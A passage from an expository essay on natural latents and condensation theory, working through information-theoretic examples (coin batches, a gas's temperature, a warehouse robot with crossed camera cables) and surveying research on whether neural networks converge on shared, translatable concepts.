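Redundancy is necessary because Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent variable, since X₁ and X₂ are independent given either one. If Alice's variable is to be a function of whatever Bob uses, it must be a function of X₁ alone and also of X₂ alone.

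If both variables are natural latents, each is a function of the other.

### Temperature and coin flips

Exact natural latents are rare, but the theorem also has an approximate version. In the approximate version, redundancy requires that each observable alone leave little uncertainty about the latent variable. Wentworth and Lorell measure this uncertainty by *entropy*, which is roughly the average number of bits needed to write down a value. They again use the Kullback-Leibler divergence, also in bits, to measure failures of mediation.

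Their standard example is a gas at equilibrium in a closed container. Any reasonably large chunk of the gas gives a precise estimate of the temperature. Given the temperature, the detailed motions in two well-separated chunks are nearly independent, because the motions are chaotic. The temperature is therefore approximately a natural latent over the chunks.

This helps de Blanc's agent somewhat. If its new physics makes the same predictions about two parts of the gas, and its new variables explain how those parts are related, then the new variables determine the temperature, at least approximately, and the agent can keep its goal. But if X₁ and X₂ are the positions and speeds of atoms, a quantum theorist might not accept them as observables. The agent would do better to use the readings of two thermometers, on which both theories can agree.

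Wentworth and Lorell calculate the errors in an example with a coin. Carol doesn't know the coin's bias and initially regards every bias from 0 to 1 as equally likely. She flips it 1,000 times (X₁), then another 1,000 times (X₂), and records the median of each batch, which is heads if most of the flips were heads. The batches are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between them with no error. The median of the first batch is nearly redundant, because the second batch usually has the same median. On average, the second batch leaves 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first batch's median.

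A rough check gives a similar figure. The medians are likely to differ only if the bias is within about 0.03 of one half. About 6 per cent of the initial possibilities fall in that range, and in those cases the second batch leaves about one bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty is about 0.06 bits.

For two observables, the theorem limits the remaining uncertainty to the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error:

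0 + 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits.

Someone who knows the bias can therefore predict Carol's median with at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty on average. Keeping the two redundancy errors separate lowers this bound to 0.058 bits, because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

The median isn't a natural latent, because it doesn't mediate between the batches. If we know only that both medians are heads, 900 heads in the first batch still makes about 900 in the second more likely. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that the bias of a die is approximately a natural latent over two batches of 500 rolls, since both batches give about the same estimate of it. But no finite number of rolls determines the bias exactly, so we would have to round it to make it redundant, and rounding leaves some dependence between the batches.

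### What Alice and Bob must already share

The approximate theorem is useful only if the errors are small. Suppose the warehouse has two simple sensors instead of cameras, the package is equally likely to be in either room, and each sensor independently identifies the right room 90 per cent of the time. The room still mediates perfectly between the sensors, but one reading leaves 0.47 bits of uncertainty about the room. The theorem then limits Alice's uncertainty to 0.94 bits. This limit is almost worthless, because she would have only 1 bit of uncertainty without any information. If each sensor took eleven independent readings while the package stayed put, the majority of a sensor's readings would be wrong only about three times in 10,000, and the limit would fall below 0.01 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping many observations into a few large chunks.

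Grouping sometimes fails because no suitable latent exists. An exact natural latent over two observables exists only if some function of one always equals some function of the other, and the observables are otherwise independent. Much of what people value doesn't meet this condition. Damage to the contents of a sealed package, for example, may leave no trace on either camera. The theorem also applies better to Wentworth's example of trees than to his example of strangers, whose happiness may leave no trace on anything Alice will ever see.

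Alice and Bob must also agree on how to divide what they observe. Suppose someone moves the package at random every lunchtime. If X₁ and X₂ are the pictures from two cameras at noon, the natural latent is the package's room. If X₁ is everything both cameras show in the morning and X₂ is everything they show in the afternoon, the natural latent is whatever lasts all day, such as the layout of the shelves. It excludes the package's morning room, which can't be inferred from the afternoon pictures. Wentworth and Lorell call it a crucial assumption that the division is agreed. They usually picture the parts as separated in space or time, though the mathematics doesn't require it.

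Agreement on observables may fail in the cases where we most want a translation. In the diamond example, the predictor can foresee what the camera will show after a complicated plan, and the people can't. Some translation may still be possible, because Alice and Bob need to agree about only two observables, but the theorem doesn't extend that translation to cases that one of them can't predict.

### Condensation

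Natural latents explain a set of observations with a single shared variable. In 2025 the mathematician Sam Eisenstat proposed a theory of *condensation*, which uses many variables with different scopes. Demski's *Condensation* (2025) explains the theory with the analogy of an information desk. The clerks keep notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. When a visitor asks several questions at once, a clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The clerks want to fetch as little text as possible, whatever the visitor asks, so they do better when they put information relevant to several questions in one notebook tagged with all of them.

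Kirchner (2026), in *Elementary Condensation*, gives a small example. A fair coin chooses between animals and tools, and then each of three words is either "cat" or "dog", or either "hammer" or "saw". Each word contains two bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. The first two words together contain only three bits, because they share a topic. Three ways of filing the information compare as follows:

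| Notebooks | Bits fetched for words 1 and 2 |
|---|---|
| One for each whole word | 4 |
| The topic, tagged with all three words, and one for each choice | 3 |
| The topic, tagged only with words 2 and 3, with word 1 stored whole | 4 |

The second arrangement is a *perfect condensation*, because for every set of questions the clerk fetches exactly as much information as the answers contain. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) explains that one condition for this is that the answer to any one question tagged on a notebook must reveal everything in the notebook. Here, any one of the words reveals the topic.

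Eisenstat proved that perfect condensations of the same material must largely agree. For any set of questions, the notebooks tagged with at least those questions in one perfect condensation together determine the contents of the notebook tagged with exactly those questions in the other. Gillen and Chiang show that the agreement between two natural latents is a special case, in which only one notebook has more than one tag.

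Demski notes that even an approximately perfect condensation isn't always possible, and the robot's original four world-states are an example. Suppose the states are equally likely, and visitors ask where the package is, where the robot is and whether the two are together. Any two of the answers determine the third, so all three contain only two bits, but no two answers share any information. If the clerks keep one notebook per answer, they have to fetch three bits for a visitor who asks all three questions. If they keep only the package's room and the robot's room, they have to fetch two bits for a visitor who asks only whether the two are together, which is a one-bit answer. They could also keep the package's room and whether the robot is with it, and work out the robot's room from those. Under every arrangement, the clerks have to fetch more bits for some visitors than the answers contain,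 and the theory gives two clerks no reason to choose the same pair.

This happens because of the third question. With only the first two, one notebook for each room would be perfect. Demski prefers to think of the theory's starting variables as questions that interest us, partly because dividing observations into variables already imposes a conceptual frame. If he is right, condensation can show that two people with the same questions will find similar concepts, but it doesn't explain where the questions come from.

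Eisenstat's *Research directions in condensation* (2026) relaxes the requirement of perfection and describes what agreement we should then expect. If the variables have sufficiently different scopes, each variable in one model matches one in the other. Otherwise, each variable in one model is determined by a small group of variables in the other. For example, two people might summarise a long random walk by recording the walker's position at a few moments. One records the halfway point and then the middle of each half, and the other divides the walk slightly differently. The two summaries share no numbers, but each person can estimate each of the other's numbers well from a few of her own.

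Eisenstat would like less artificial examples. He suspects that his condition won't hold for many natural cases, including the colours at different points in a visual scene. When two scopes are as closely related as a branch and the shape of its tree, it becomes hard to separate the information about them.

### Whether networks converge in practice

Shared concepts have more empirical support than the list of assumptions might suggest. Wentworth and Lorell point out that babies learn words from a handful of examples, so they must have narrowed down the possible meanings before hearing the word. Researchers have also found many interpretable features in neural networks and have successfully merged parts of different networks. In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that networks are converging on a common representation of the world. They reported that larger vision and language models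 tend to match more closely in which items they represent as similar. To compare a vision model with a language model, they had to pair pictures with captions, so their evidence also relies on observations that someone has already matched.

Eisenstat's *Concepts, information, and objectivity*, presented in a September 2026 talk, treated such correspondences as empirical observations that still need a theoretical explanation. Nobody appears to have shown that his theorem explains them. Kirchner came closest, by scoring features taken from small language models as if they were notebooks. In artificial data with seven planted concepts, a sparse autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the possible improvement over storing each item separately. It also beat the other methods on the openings of children's stories. Principal component analysis, an older method, did better when the shared information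 was which of 50 words had come first, because the autoencoder used each of its few features for a single word.

On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than storing the words separately. Kirchner thinks this is because he treated each position in a passage as an observable, and that using grammatical phrases instead might work better. He also stresses that he hasn't tested the theorem's prediction that two good sets of features agree.

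Other researchers have proved *identifiability* results, which give conditions under which the data determine the hidden variables, usually except for their names or order. *Nonparametric Identification of Latent Concepts* (Zheng and colleagues, 2025) shows that sufficiently varied classes of data can reveal hidden concepts without assuming what kind of concepts they are. It also proves that, under similar conditions, two models with the same predictions must agree on which concepts go with which classes, up to the order of the concepts. The recordings of the robot that never left room A lacked this kind of variety.

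*Concept Component Analysis* (2026) shows that if hidden concepts generate the text, the possible next words are varied enough, and the text leaves almost no doubt about the concepts, then a language model's activity is a linear mixture of the logarithms of the concepts' probabilities. The last condition is hard to meet. For example, a single beep from the sensor that beeps more often when the package is in A leaves 0.72 bits of doubt about the room. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) treats sparse autoencoders and similar tools as attempts to identify the process that generated the data, and gives a general theorem about when they can succeed. All these results describe what we can recover if the data came from a process of the assumed kind.

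### What a translated variable is about

Even an exact translation between two models may not show that both have beliefs about the same thing. The natural latents theorem allows Bob's variable to be X₁ itself, so it applies even if Bob has only a recording from the first camera. Alice can work out the package's room from the recording, but it would be odd to conclude that the recording has a belief about the package. The theorem guarantees that the information is present, but not that Bob uses it or that anyone could find the function in a reasonable time. Wentworth and Lorell leave it to the people trying to communicate to find out which words refer to which latent variables.

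Two variables can also translate into each other perfectly even though they are about different things. Suppose an engineer watches the warehouse on two screens marked "Room A" and "Room B", and the robot receives the same two video feeds. The installer crossed the cables, so the screen marked "Room A" shows room B. Exactly one screen shows the package at any time, so looking at either screen is enough to tell which one shows it, and the remaining speckle on the two screens is independent. The engineer and the robot agree perfectly about what the screens will show.

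The engineer's variable has the values "package in A" and "package in B", which she sets by reading the marks on the screens, and the robot's has the values *s*₁ and *s*₂. Both variables are natural latents over the two pictures, so each is a function of the other, and "package in A" corresponds to *s*₁. But the cables were already crossed when the robot learned to collect packages. A package in room B causes *s*₁, and *s*₁ sends the robot to room B, where it finds the package. By the standards of indication and of training, *s*₁ is about the package being in B.

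The engineer's belief is about room A, a room she has often walked into, and it is false. If she relies on the translation, she will record that the robot believes the package is in A, and she won't understand why it sets off for B. The translation has matched the two variables by their roles in predicting the pictures. It would also match their contents if the pictures were connected to the rooms in the same way for her as for the robot, but she can't tell from the probabilities in the two models whether they are. She can find out by carrying a package into room A and asking a colleague which screen it appears on.
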